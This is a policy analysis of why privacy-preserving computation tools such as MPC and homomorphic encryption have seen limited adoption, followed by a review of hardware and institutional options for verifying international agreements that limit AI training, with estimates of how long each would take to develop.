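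The other three speakers also emphasized regulation. Nigel Smart named existing regulations as the main problem and the complexity of MPC systems as the second. Jordan Brandt, who runs the MPC company Inpher, named regulatory clarity, market awareness and education. Meta's Sanjay Saravanan would also choose regulatory clarity if he had to name one thing, but he thought a bigger challenge was that many companies see privacy as a cost.

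They agreed less on whether the technology was ready. Saravanan's team still had to show that MPC could handle billions of rows, and it had spent about a year building protocols to combine two companies' datasets. Baron said that MPC had not "fully arrived" in real use and that each system still needed careful engineering. He thought that within about five years a programming language might let non-experts build "80 percent solutions", which would work but run less efficiently than an expert's. Brandt thought MPC was already usable enough and pointed to commercial deployments, though he sells such systems.

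Baron's two statements are consistent if "works" means that a team of specialists can build a secure system for a well-chosen task. Most organisations do not have such a team. Even if Baron is right about the technology, AI might supply some of the missing expertise and so bring MPC into wider use sooner.

The panel also discussed who would pay for MPC. Smart said companies don't spend heavily just to protect their customers' privacy, and will adopt MPC when it makes them money. Brandt described a project with the bank BNY Mellon, which found that using a second bank's private data could improve fraud detection by up to 20 per cent. All four speakers had worked on MPC or funded it, and none represented an organisation that had turned it down.

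### Too few people who can build it

Agrawal, Binns and colleagues interviewed nine experts in 2020 for *Exploring Design and Governance Challenges in the Development of Privacy-Preserving Computation* (2021). The experts were researchers, industry practitioners, policy specialists and a designer. The interviews lasted 35 to 75 minutes each and covered homomorphic encryption, MPC and differential privacy, which adds random noise to results to hide individuals.

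One cryptographer called homomorphic encryption "brittle". A developer using an older method such as RSA mainly chooses the key length, but homomorphic encryption requires many choices, and a small change to one can make the system much slower or less secure. For example, if a developer sets up a scheme for up to ten multiplications in a row and the company later needs eleven, the developer may have to choose new settings for the whole system.

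Software libraries help less than one might expect. Those that hide the details are easy to use but slow, because the best speeds depend on tricks specific to each calculation, while developers who use libraries that expose the details need a cryptographer. Another researcher said that a successful project also needs data scientists, security engineers and subject experts, and that it is very hard to bring them all together with the right incentives. A consultant who installed MPC for clients found that each stored its data differently, which the cryptography did not solve.

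The policy specialists were more optimistic about the technology than the people fitting it to real data. They also saw the law as a reason to adopt it, which makes Baron's legal barrier a source of demand too. One pointed out that rules against money laundering push banks to collect more data while privacy law pushes them to collect less, and thought the technology could satisfy both. A government adviser said it could help an agency show that an intrusion into people's privacy was proportionate.

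Some developers give the tools little thought. *We are not Future-ready* (2025) gathered the views of 25 AI developers in Europe. Seven commented on homomorphic encryption, and their comments were overwhelmingly negative. Four doubted that it could be applied to AI models, one stressed its cost and slowness, and one complained of a lack of standards. MPC barely came up, and a company whose developers never propose it will not reach the stage where the law could be an obstacle.

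Fischer, Trummová and colleagues (2024), in *The Challenges of Bringing Cryptography from Research Papers to Products*, studied the wider path from theory to use. They interviewed 21 cryptography experts, each with at least ten years' experience, for a median of 84 minutes. Most agreed that research funding rewards published papers. Turning an idea into code that others can safely use takes a lot of work and earns little credit. One interviewee said that academics remove safety checks from their code to make it faster, because speed makes a paper more appealing. Another spent a whole weekend trying to install a research tool, without success.

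Few people can explain the mathematics to engineers and the engineering to mathematicians. One interviewee put the number at about half a dozen. Another thought that more could do it, but that large companies pay them well to do other things.

Fischer and colleagues sought out people who had got cryptography adopted. These experts know what adoption requires, but they may underestimate barriers that stopped others. Practitioners writing in Communications of the ACM add that MPC research has paid too little attention to the people who would use it, which suggests a shortage of suitable products as well as of experts.

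### People whose data goes in

Some uses also depend on the consent of people who will never see the software. In *Comprehension from Chaos* (2022), Kacsmar, Duddu and colleagues interviewed 22 people about computing on private data. The participants struggled with abstract definitions but found concrete examples helpful. They cared most about the purpose of the analysis.

Explaining the technology better may not win much support. McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, tested explanations of TEEs on 966 American adults in two online surveys in early 2024. Only about 7 per cent had heard of TEEs. Participants imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart-home device that would store their data in a TEE.

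The first survey compared 12 short explanations. Plain language and a specific example of an attack that a TEE prevents both improved understanding. Participants correctly answered 86.5 per cent of the questions about what a TEE can do, but only 71.5 per cent of those that were mostly about its limits. Their willingness to take part or buy the device hardly varied with the explanation. In each scenario, between 20 and 22.4 per cent were definitely willing, and about half said "maybe". Many of the questions participants asked concerned risks that a TEE does not address.

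*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) analyses 795 responses from a survey of 833 job seekers in Europe. The audits would check whether hiring software discriminates, which requires sensitive facts such as applicants' ethnicity. In the proposed system, each fact is represented by a number, and a third party creates two shares by adding a random mask to that number and subtracting the same mask from it. For example, if the number is 3 and the mask is 500, the shares are 503 and −497. Their average is 3, but neither share is meant to reveal it on its own. The hiring company holds one share and the third party holds the other.

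The third party creates the mask, however, so it could work out the number unless it discards what it saw, and applicants had good reason to care who it was. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average acceptance score was 76.9 for a research centre, 72.8 for a non-profit organisation and 56.7 for a specialised company. Splitting the data between two holders, which is the protection MPC adds, raised acceptance from 76.2 to 86.5, about half the difference between a research centre and a company.

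When participants ranked seven features of an audit, they put the privacy protection first and payment near the bottom. But in five choices between complete designs, payment had the largest influence and the privacy protection came fourth. The results of these choices depend partly on the options offered, since a five-dollar gift card is clearly better than nothing, while even the weaker form of protection included encryption. Both surveys measured what people said they would do, so real refusals could be more or less common.

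### How a missing standard stops a purchase

Fischer and colleagues say cryptographic research usually reaches products through standards. Cryptographers publish a method, others try to break it, and a standards body writes an exact specification. Programmers implement the specification in libraries, which companies use in their products. Companies help write standards to make their systems work with others, to comply with rules, or to have a selling point.

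Suppose a hospital wants to buy MPC software to compare its patients' outcomes with another hospital's. Its security officer asks whether an independent laboratory has tested the cryptography. Without a standard, the laboratory has nothing to test against. The other hospital may have bought a product that cannot exchange shares with this one. And if data leaks, neither hospital can defend itself by showing that it followed accepted practice. The first hospital could hire a cryptographer to judge the product, but it is easier not to buy it.

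American federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use products validated under FIPS 140, a standard that accepts only approved methods. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regards data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unprotected. An agency therefore cannot meet the requirement with a new scheme alone, however strong its mathematics.

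Writing a standard is slow. In 2016 NIST called for encryption methods that could resist quantum computers, and it published the first resulting standards in 2024. Fischer and colleagues' interviewees described the work as tedious and poorly rewarded, and stressed that participants have their own interests. When engineers were finishing TLS 1.3, which secures web traffic, a group representing about 100 large American financial firms fought to restore an older type of key. That type of key let the firms monitor their own traffic cheaply, but anyone who stole the key could read past conversations. One interviewee recalled a consultant trying to make his own smart-card protocol an international standard even though cryptographers had broken it in several ways.

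The developers who complain about missing standards are only partly right, because standards bodies have already covered some of the ground. The international bodies ISO and IEC publish standards jointly, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes those for the internet. These are some of the main documents they had published by 2025:

| Tool | Published standards | What they leave open |
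|---|---|---|
| MPC | ISO/IEC 4922, with a general part (2023) and a part on secret sharing (2024) | Other ways of doing MPC, and whole applications |
| Homomorphic encryption | ISO/IEC 18033-6 (2019), for two older schemes | Fully homomorphic schemes, for which ISO/IEC was preparing a separate series |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | ISO/IEC 9798-5 (2009), for proving identity | General proofs about a computation |
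| Attestation | IETF documents on the roles of the parties (2023) and the format of the signed statement (2025) | Whether a given chip resists attack |

In 2025, NIST also published a second draft of a call for methods that split cryptographic work among several parties. The call covers fully homomorphic encryption and zero-knowledge proofs as well. NIST intends to collect and study methods before deciding what to recommend.

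The standards therefore cover the simplest uses best. A secret-sharing system like the salary example can follow a published standard, but none of the standards in the table yet covers a proof that an AI company ran a particular model. A common attestation format lets different companies' software read the same signed statement. It would not have prevented the theft of signing keys in the TEE.fail attack, and a statement forged with stolen keys can still follow the format.

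### When computing counts as sharing

European data-protection law applies to the processing of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A company considering MPC needs to know whether a random-looking share is personal data and whether sending it to a server counts as disclosing it. *Corporate Data Sharing* (Starnecker, 2024), a thesis that draws on 20 expert interviews, lists legal uncertainty and the fear of revealing trade secrets among the reasons companies hold back data.

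Estonia's data protection inspectorate gave a favourable answer for one study in 2014. In September 2025, the European Union's highest court made a helpful ruling in a case about coded comments that an EU agency had sent to a consultancy. It held that the same data can be personal for the organisation that can link the codes to names but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of doing so.

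On that reasoning, a server that holds one random share might not hold personal data. But the case did not concern MPC, and the answer could change if the server operators could easily combine their shares. The organisation that splits the records still handles personal data when it does so.

Brandt told ACM Queue that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, had recommended MPC. However, the board's 2021 recommendations cover only data leaving the European Economic Area, and they accept MPC as a safeguard only under strict conditions. The processors must be in different jurisdictions, there must be no evidence that the authorities there are cooperating to combine the pieces of data, and the protocol must withstand a participant who breaks the rules. The last condition did not apply to the Danish and Boston systems because they kept their data in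 their own countries, but they would have failed it. Brandt conceded that regulators' support had not yet led to specifications in the regulations.

Newer law also leaves the choice of tool open. He and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act allows companies to process sensitive data to detect bias in high-risk systems if they use state-of-the-art privacy measures. MPC is an obvious candidate, but a company must still decide whether its version meets that standard. Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci (2025) note in *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* that Britain's data protection authority has expressed caution about using differential privacy to comply with the law.

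These documents partly confirm what Baron and the others report. European law does not forbid MPC, but a company often has to work out for itself how the law applies, so each new adopter pays lawyers to answer much the same question. A regulator could save them this expense by publishing detailed answers for common designs, which makes guidance a promising use of public money.

### What people were asked, and when

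These interviews and surveys give little evidence on whether better AI would have removed the barriers. The researchers asked mainly about obstacles, needs and attitudes. AI came up mostly as something that would use private data, and seldom as help for the people building the tools. Baron, one of the few exceptions, expected "AI-powered capabilities" to help people find out what information organisations hold about them.

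Many of the answers are also old. The UaESMC interviews date from 2012, Agrawal and colleagues' from 2020 and the ACM Queue discussion from 2023. None of these people could have handed a large programming task to an AI agent. The cryptographer who said in 2020 that a company needed a team of experts was right about the options at the time, but we can't infer from that whether a company would need the same team now.

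Legal and political barriers have probably changed less since then. For example, a model that can write MPC code does not change what the Swedish tax office is allowed to disclose. The older interviews are therefore likely to be more reliable about law, liability and demand than about expertise. But even on those topics, they mostly concern business and government statistics, and no interviewee was deciding whether to let a rival state monitor their country's data centres.

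### Barriers that AI could and could not lower

| Reported barrier | What AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce expertise | Choose settings, write code and look for flaws | Somebody must answer for mistakes |
| Hard-to-use software and mismatched data | Connect systems and convert formats | The parties must agree what each figure means |
| Contracts and legal opinions | Draft them and find relevant rules | Officials and courts must accept them |
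| Analysts' need to see the data | Check hidden records for errors | The parties must trust the model and the TEE |
| Slow standards | Draft text, write test programs and find weaknesses | Companies and governments must agree |
| Liability | Reduce the chance of a leak | Somebody must bear the loss if one happens |
| No legal mandate or demand | Little directly | A legislature must act or a buyer must see a benefit |
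| Distrust of the host | Inspect some of its conduct | People must accept the host and the inspector |

The case for AI is strongest where companies lack expertise. Much of the work that Agrawal and colleagues' interviewees described consists of choosing settings, rewriting calculations and converting data, and software can test many of the results. But a system with bad settings may give correct answers while leaking secrets, and a company without a cryptographer would not notice. AI would have to help check the work as well as do it, and the company would need some reason to trust the check.

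Some expert decisions also have no correct technical answer. Schneider and colleagues describe a retailer that wants to anonymise its sales data. It must choose which data to share, whether to protect customers or whole shops, which details to hide, and how strongly. Each choice affects what the data are worth. Schneider and colleagues also report that adopting differential privacy for a seven-question American census dataset took a large team more than five years, and argue that most such work cannot be left to a software package. An AI adviser could set out the consequences of each choice, but the retailer would still have to decide how much profit to give up for its customers' privacy.

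AI could likewise help with only part of the legal work. It could speed up drafting, but the university that refused to hold Boston's payroll data feared being liable for a leak, and a well-drafted contract only settles who pays for one. Insurance, or a law limiting the liability of hosts who follow a standard, would address that fear more directly. Insurers might charge less if AI made leaks much rarer, but it may not, because attackers can use AI too.

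Trust may be the hardest to change. Unlike a printed explanation, an AI model can patiently answer each person's questions, and McCall and colleagues' participants asked 310 of them. Yet people in that survey who understood TEEs better were hardly more willing to rely on them, and the job seekers cared a great deal about who held their data. If a company puts an AI model in charge of the data, people also have to trust the model.

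## Estimates of readiness and lead time for verifying agreements between states

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size. Each has data centres full of AI chips and suspects that the other will cheat. Verifying this agreement would demand far more of coordination tools than a beet auction or a wage survey did. Researchers' estimates of how long it would take to get the verification equipment ready range from several months to eight years, mainly because they are considering different equipment.

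### What an inspector must establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's job into four parts. The first two concern the computing that a government declares, and the others concern computing it might be hiding:

- The declared models and their outputs came from the code and data that the government named.
- Those models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires, such as an acceptable result on a safety test.
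- The declared work accounts for everything the known data centres did.
- There are no secret data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

The third part is accounting for how chips are used. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its owner can show what the chips were doing for 6.9 million of them, 300,000 remain unexplained, which is too few for a banned training run that needs two million. But ten such data centres would have three million unexplained chip-hours, which is enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect cheats to spread a secret run over many sites in this way, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

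For the fourth part, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factories and then check that they stay where their owners say they are.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance alone. Three of them get evidence from people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. These need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The other three rely on hardware built into the AI chips or attached to them.

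### Features built into chips

Many leading AI chips already have some useful features. One is secure boot, which stops a chip from starting unless its basic software carries an approved signature. Another is confidential computing, which means running work in a TEE and attesting to it.

The Oxford Martin School proposes combining confidential computing with a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard together. The owner's chips produce cryptographic commitments to the code, data and model they use. The owner later sends the originals to the neutral data centre, where a computer checks that they match the commitments and runs the agreed tests. The inspectors learn only the results. Both sides would inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously to prevent physical attacks like those on today's TEEs.

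Other proposals require new features, such as a meter that counts a chip's arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares several designs. One spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, and each block allows a limited amount of computing before it needs a new licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 0.5 per cent of the transistors on an Nvidia H100. A cheaper design would adapt the performance counters already in the H100. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined cheat, because engineers designed the counters to find faults and ordinary control software can access them.

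Rival governments also have to trust new features. According to the Oxford Martin School, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. China could not easily confirm that a meter in an American chip only counts, and the United States would have the same trouble with a chip from Huawei.

### Network taps

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which constantly exchange data. A network tap is a device that intercepts this traffic. The Oxford Martin School and Baker and colleagues describe similar schemes, which would work roughly as follows:

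1. Both sides inspect the tap and the enclosures around the chips to make sure that no data can take another route.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and gives the hashes to the inspectors as a commitment.
3. The owner stores the traffic and declares what work the chips were doing.
4. The inspectors pick a period to check. The owner sends the records for that period to a secure computing cluster that both sides trust, which compares them with the hashes.
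5. The cluster repeats some of the declared work and checks whether it produces the same traffic.
6. Only the verdict leaves the cluster.

The fifth step is the hardest. Baker and colleagues say that showing the chips did only the declared work is an open problem. An owner might run extra computations while a chip waits for data. Even if the declaration is honest, a rerun may not reproduce the traffic exactly, because AI arithmetic varies slightly.

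Encryption is another difficulty, because a data centre that wants to keep out foreign spies may encrypt the traffic between its chips, and the tap would then record only scrambled data. Either the owner would have to give the secure cluster the keys, or the tap would have to sit where the data is still readable, which would make the tap a target for spies.

### Analog sensors

An analog sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the electricity a data centre uses. It never handles the owner's data, so it has little to leak. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much computing took place and compare that with how much the declared jobs should have needed. They would also rerun random pieces of those jobs on trusted chips to confirm that the jobs were real.

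Suppose the meters record 7.2 million chip-hours of work, but the declared jobs should have taken only five million if run efficiently. The unexplained 2.2 million could come from inefficient programming or a secret training run. To tell which, inspectors need a good estimate of how efficiently a job can run on particular chips. Baker and colleagues list making this estimate as an unsolved problem, along with detecting jobs that an owner has designed to defeat the reruns.

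Power readings can also suggest what kind of work is under way. Training tends to use more electricity and to draw it in large, coordinated peaks, while serving a finished model to users draws power more evenly. Ansari reports that software using power readings and other measurements has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If ten jobs in 1,000 are training runs and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 of the other 990 jobs. The result also comes from data centres where nobody was trying to deceive the software, and nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises training.

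Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler method: limiting how fast data can enter or leave a group of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve users, because text needs very little capacity. Training one model across many groups would be slow, because the groups would have to exchange updates to its weights repeatedly. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send over a link that carries one megabyte a second. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. Better training methods weaken the limit by reducing the data exchanged. If an owner could compress the updates a hundredfold, each would take about half an hour.

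### The guarantee processor

A guarantee processor is a small secure computer that supervises one AI chip. Its designers call the general approach flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG:

1. A technician seals the AI chip and the guarantee processor inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it.
2. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor.
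3. The processor follows rules that both governments have approved. It might count operations, save snapshots of the chip's memory, or control which other chips it can connect to.
4. The processor signs a report for the inspectors. In stricter versions it also stops the chip when the chip reaches a limit.

One sealed box is easier to protect than thousands of blocks spread over a chip, but a single successful attack on the box defeats the whole mechanism. Ansari also points out that nobody has published figures on how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor.

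In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that a country could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism it designed and later use the flaw to restrict a rival's chips. A government might therefore accept a processor that only reports and refuse one that can shut down its data centres.

### The estimates and how researchers made them

In 2024, Onni Aarne and co-authors gave the longest estimate, for new features built into AI chips. Ansari reports that, by their estimate, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the features, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The estimate is a judgement about a project that nobody has carried out, and Ansari cites a separate review that found no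 working prototypes.

Ansari's own study rates the maturity of verification mechanisms instead of predicting when they will be ready. He collected 20 proposed mechanisms from publications between 2022 and 2026 and rated each on a four-point scale, from deployable now to speculative. Where sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating. He rated cloud companies' billing records as deployable now. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, were among the least mature. The ratings depend on published work, so they would not reflect a prototype that a company or intelligence agency kept secret.

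Baker and colleagues drew on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. They found a plausible way to address every difficulty they identified, but expect that states could get round the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. The main open problems they list are in hardware, computer science and organisation. For example, someone has to design and manufacture taps, invent a reliable way to analyse what they record, and fund trials in which experts try to cheat.

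A 27-author study from the Oxford Martin School is more optimistic. It assesses whether governments could verify five families of agreements today and after five years of serious effort. It makes pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can easily train large models across scattered data centres, but still concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Governments cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres but could within a few years. Rules about AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even then. According to the study, off-chip devices might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy.

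Scher and Thiergart based their estimates on a literature review and discussions with experts, and assumed strong political support. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

| Source | Equipment | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Aarne and co-authors, as cited by Ansari | New features in AI chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread |
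| Scher and Thiergart | A guarantee processor fitted to existing chips | Under 2 years to design and test, then installation |
| Oxford Martin School | Off-chip devices | Perhaps several months |
| Oxford Martin School | A full system for data-centre rules | A few years of serious effort |
| Ansari | On-chip metering | Needs research and development |

These studies are not independent. Aarne and Scher both co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on that report and on Baker and colleagues' paper. Where the studies agree, it may be partly because the same small group of people wrote them.

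### Why retrofitting shortens the wait

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates are for different equipment. The eight-year estimate is for a new kind of chip, while the estimate of several months is for a separate device. The guarantee processor adds to the confusion because Ansari discusses it as a form of on-chip metering, while Baker and colleagues group it with network taps.

Bringing a new chip feature into use means waiting for the next suitable chip design and then for data centres to buy enough of the new chips. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, chips without it would provide only a sixteenth of the total after four years. But the old chips would still have all their computing power, so a government could use them for a secret training run unless inspectors registered and guarded them.

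A retrofitted device avoids most of this wait because it works with chips that are already in place. It also does not need the most advanced manufacturing, so factories that make older kinds of chip could produce it under the supervision of both governments. This makes it easier to trust and quicker to build.

Sources still disagree about how much a working device proves. The Oxford Martin School says many questions about difficulty, cost and time remain unanswered for a tap scheme covering whole data centres. Several months may be enough to build a device, but the unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues identify concern whether a state could fool it. Ansari thinks inspectors should aim for equipment that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than equipment that nobody can tamper with. That would be easier to achieve, but a government that feared losing its lead within weeks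 might want more than evidence of tampering after the fact.

The time saved could decide whether verification is ready soon enough to be useful. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to be able to do all of their companies' research by about 2028. They also cite a forecast by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that AI will do more than 99 per cent of that work by 2032. If governments want limits in place before AI reaches that point, new chips would almost certainly arrive too late for the companies' date and probably for METR's too. A retrofitted device that took two years to design would not be installed until just after the start of 2029, so only the fastest estimates for off-chip equipment meet the companies' date.

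AI could shorten the design stage. The estimates by Aarne and co-authors and by Scher and Thiergart date from 2024, and the length of software tasks that AI can complete has since doubled about every seven months, according to measurements that Fist and colleagues cite. If AI halved the development time for new chip features, the total would fall from 5.5 to 8 years to 4.75 to 6 years, because replacing chips would still take four years. For a retrofit that takes two years to design and, say, one year to install, halving the design time would cut the wait from three years to two. AI would therefore save a larger share of the time on the faster retrofit route, where the unsolved problems include a lot of software.

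### Work that is hard to hurry

Scher and Thiergart list projects that must start early because their steps have to be done in order. Besides guarantee processors, these include building data centres that both sides trust, registering existing chips, tracking the chip supply chain, and protecting models from theft. More engineers would not help much with a step that cannot begin until a building is finished or a government agrees to admit inspectors.

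Earning trust in the equipment is slow for a similar reason. Aarne and Petrie describe three ways for rival countries to settle on a guarantee processor. They could adopt an existing commercial design, but chip firms hurry products to market and rarely plan for attacks by governments. They could design a new one together and make each side justify every choice, which would make a deliberate weakness hard to hide. Or each bloc could make its own processor to the same specification. Every signal would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A weakness planted by one side would be of little use, because the other side's processor would block it. Duplicating the security parts might raise their share of the total cost from 5 to 10 per cent.

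Aarne and Petrie expect governments to begin with a basic standard and improve it over time. An international body would also have to oversee the factories and keep a register of chips. In the earlier timing model, this work falls partly under institutions and partly under hardware, because engineers cannot finish the design until governments agree on who will check it.

Physical inspections can fill some of the gap. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres.

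### The money and people involved

In August 2026, Fist and colleagues wrote that even optimistic counts found "barely 50 people" working on technical AI verification worldwide. Funders granted $4.1 million for flexHEG hardware in 2024 and announced a further $2 million to $10 million in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, initiated a workshop in Berkeley that about 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits attended.

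The participants in Berkeley mostly agreed on a first version to build. A government would declare its computing work, and inspectors would check it using retrofitted devices and a secure cluster that lets very little data out. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. Small demonstrations could use parts already on sale. A network card with its own processor is easy to experiment with, while a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task offers better security.

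Hardware for testing is expensive compared with these budgets. According to Fist and colleagues, a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes tens of millions. All the grants made in 2024 would have bought one rack and left little for salaries. Money is therefore very likely a constraint, and an amount that is moderate by the AI industry's standards could make a large difference.

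Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, propose an AI Verification Consortium to coordinate the work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for evaluating AI models, would lead it with industry. The consortium would give grants, lend out test hardware, build a data centre whose work outsiders can verify, and run prize competitions. In the most ambitious competition, teams would receive small clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. They could win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one.

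There is some evidence that prizes can help. The ZPrize competitions distributed more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography, and Fist and colleagues report average speed-ups of between 2.3 and 11.3 times. But speed is easy to measure, and it is harder to write contest rules for security against a foreign intelligence agency. Fist and colleagues accept that a mock competition could not match such an opponent.

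They also acknowledge that other countries might distrust equipment developed under American leadership, but think the work is too urgent to wait for international participation. That may be right for early prototypes, but leaving other countries out could delay the final design, because China might insist on starting again with a joint process like the one Aarne and Petrie describe. The Berkeley workshop found that China had almost no researchers working on treaty verification, so few people there could assess an American design quickly.

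### Checking where chips are

The United States is closer to requiring a much simpler form of verification, which shows where a chip is but not what it is doing. The requirement is meant to stop people from taking advanced AI chips to China in breach of American export controls.

In the most demanding version, a server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but not closer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because a computer near the server could then answer in its place.

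*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that regulators could introduce location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". CSET recommends timed messages supported by physical inspections, and expects them to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it also finds that significant shortcomings limit the checks' value.

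The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the law taking effect, the government would have to require a security mechanism on exported chips, using techniques feasible when the law was passed. Timed messages would qualify, as would periodic inspections. Rehman objects that owners could hide evidence before an inspection they knew was coming, and that the deadline is too long.

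Industry accounts conflict on whether chip-tracking technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

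In November the act was one of three chip-security bills the Senate was considering for its annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, counts three export-control bills in the package and says Scott's approval was the last it needed. Congress still had to vote on the final text, so location checks were not yet law.

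If Foster's account is accurate, the lack of a legal requirement has held this tool back, rather than a need for better AI or new hardware. This supports part (a) of the claim for one narrow use, but it is much weaker evidence about treaties, because the United States can impose conditions on its own exports without China's consent. A law aimed at keeping chips out of China could make Beijing more suspicious of American security features, although it would also give engineers practice tracking chips on a large scale.

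### Working equipment without an agreement

Nuclear arms control is a test of whether working equipment leads to an agreement. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative to let the agency's inspectors check plutonium from dismantled weapons. The inspectors had to be sure that a sealed container held weapons material, but the material's shape and composition were secret.

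The engineers' solution was an information barrier. Detectors measured the radiation coming from the container, and a shielded computer compared the measurements with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The inspectors saw only a green or red light. The secure cluster uses the same idea when it checks a data centre's records and releases only a verdict.

By 2002 the participants had demonstrated prototypes and drafted a model legal agreement. They then declared the work finished, but neither government placed its weapons material under the system. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin, who had supported the idea, had left office, and their successors did not pursue it.

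The case shows that good equipment does not necessarily bring agreement sooner, since the obstacle in 2002 was political. But the six years of work may also have mattered. If the equipment had been ready in 1996, when both presidents wanted inspections, they might have used it before they left office. This is uncertain because legal questions caused part of the delay, but it suggests that governments may lose interest during a long development period.

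Negotiations over the 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles turned out better. The Oxford Martin School credits new methods of verifying missiles with widening the political options near the end of the Cold War and eventually making the treaty possible. Both governments wanted a deal, and each needed to know that the other would keep to it.

### Whether ready verification would change leaders' choices

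Participants in the Berkeley workshop did not settle how much tested equipment would influence political leaders. Those who expected a large effect noted that verification would directly address the most common argument for racing ahead, which is that a rival would not stop. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, has asked whether China would pause if the United States did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he can imagine full restraint only if truly reliable verification is possible.

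Others replied that governments currently believe the benefits of faster AI outweigh the risks. A government that wants to move fast for its own reasons will not slow down just because it can check on its rival. It may cite the rival's behaviour as its reason because that is easier to defend in public than its own ambitions.

A simple example shows the disagreement. Suppose a government assigns a value of 6 to a race, 10 to an agreement that both states keep, and 0 to an agreement that only it keeps. It will prefer the agreement only if it thinks the other state is more than 60 per cent likely to comply. If verification raises its estimate from 50 to 80 per cent, the expected value of the agreement rises from 5 to 8, and the government signs. But if it assigns a value of only 5 to an agreement that both states keep, it will prefer to race even when it is certain that the other state would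 comply.

Public statements do not show which of these describes the US or Chinese government, and the answer could change. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Fist and colleagues list several company leaders who have said they would support managing that pace. The two governments also have a dialogue on AI, which Fist and colleagues want them to use to prepare verification measures, but neither the dialogue nor these statements commit either government to a limit.

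A crisis could change the values much faster than engineers could build the equipment. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 11 September attacks led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation. After a comparable disaster involving AI, leaders might want an agreement within months. If the only ways to verify one by then were intrusive inspections or closing data centres, they might have to choose between a very blunt agreement and none. Fist and colleagues fear that without better verification technology, "pacing" AI development could mean pausing it.

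This is the best reason to develop the equipment before there is political demand for it, and it holds even if the sceptics are right about today's leaders. It depends on the chance of such a change of mind, which nobody can estimate well, but at the present level of spending even a small chance could justify the cost of prototypes and trials. Fitting devices to every large data centre would cost far more and would need the consent of the governments and companies that own them.

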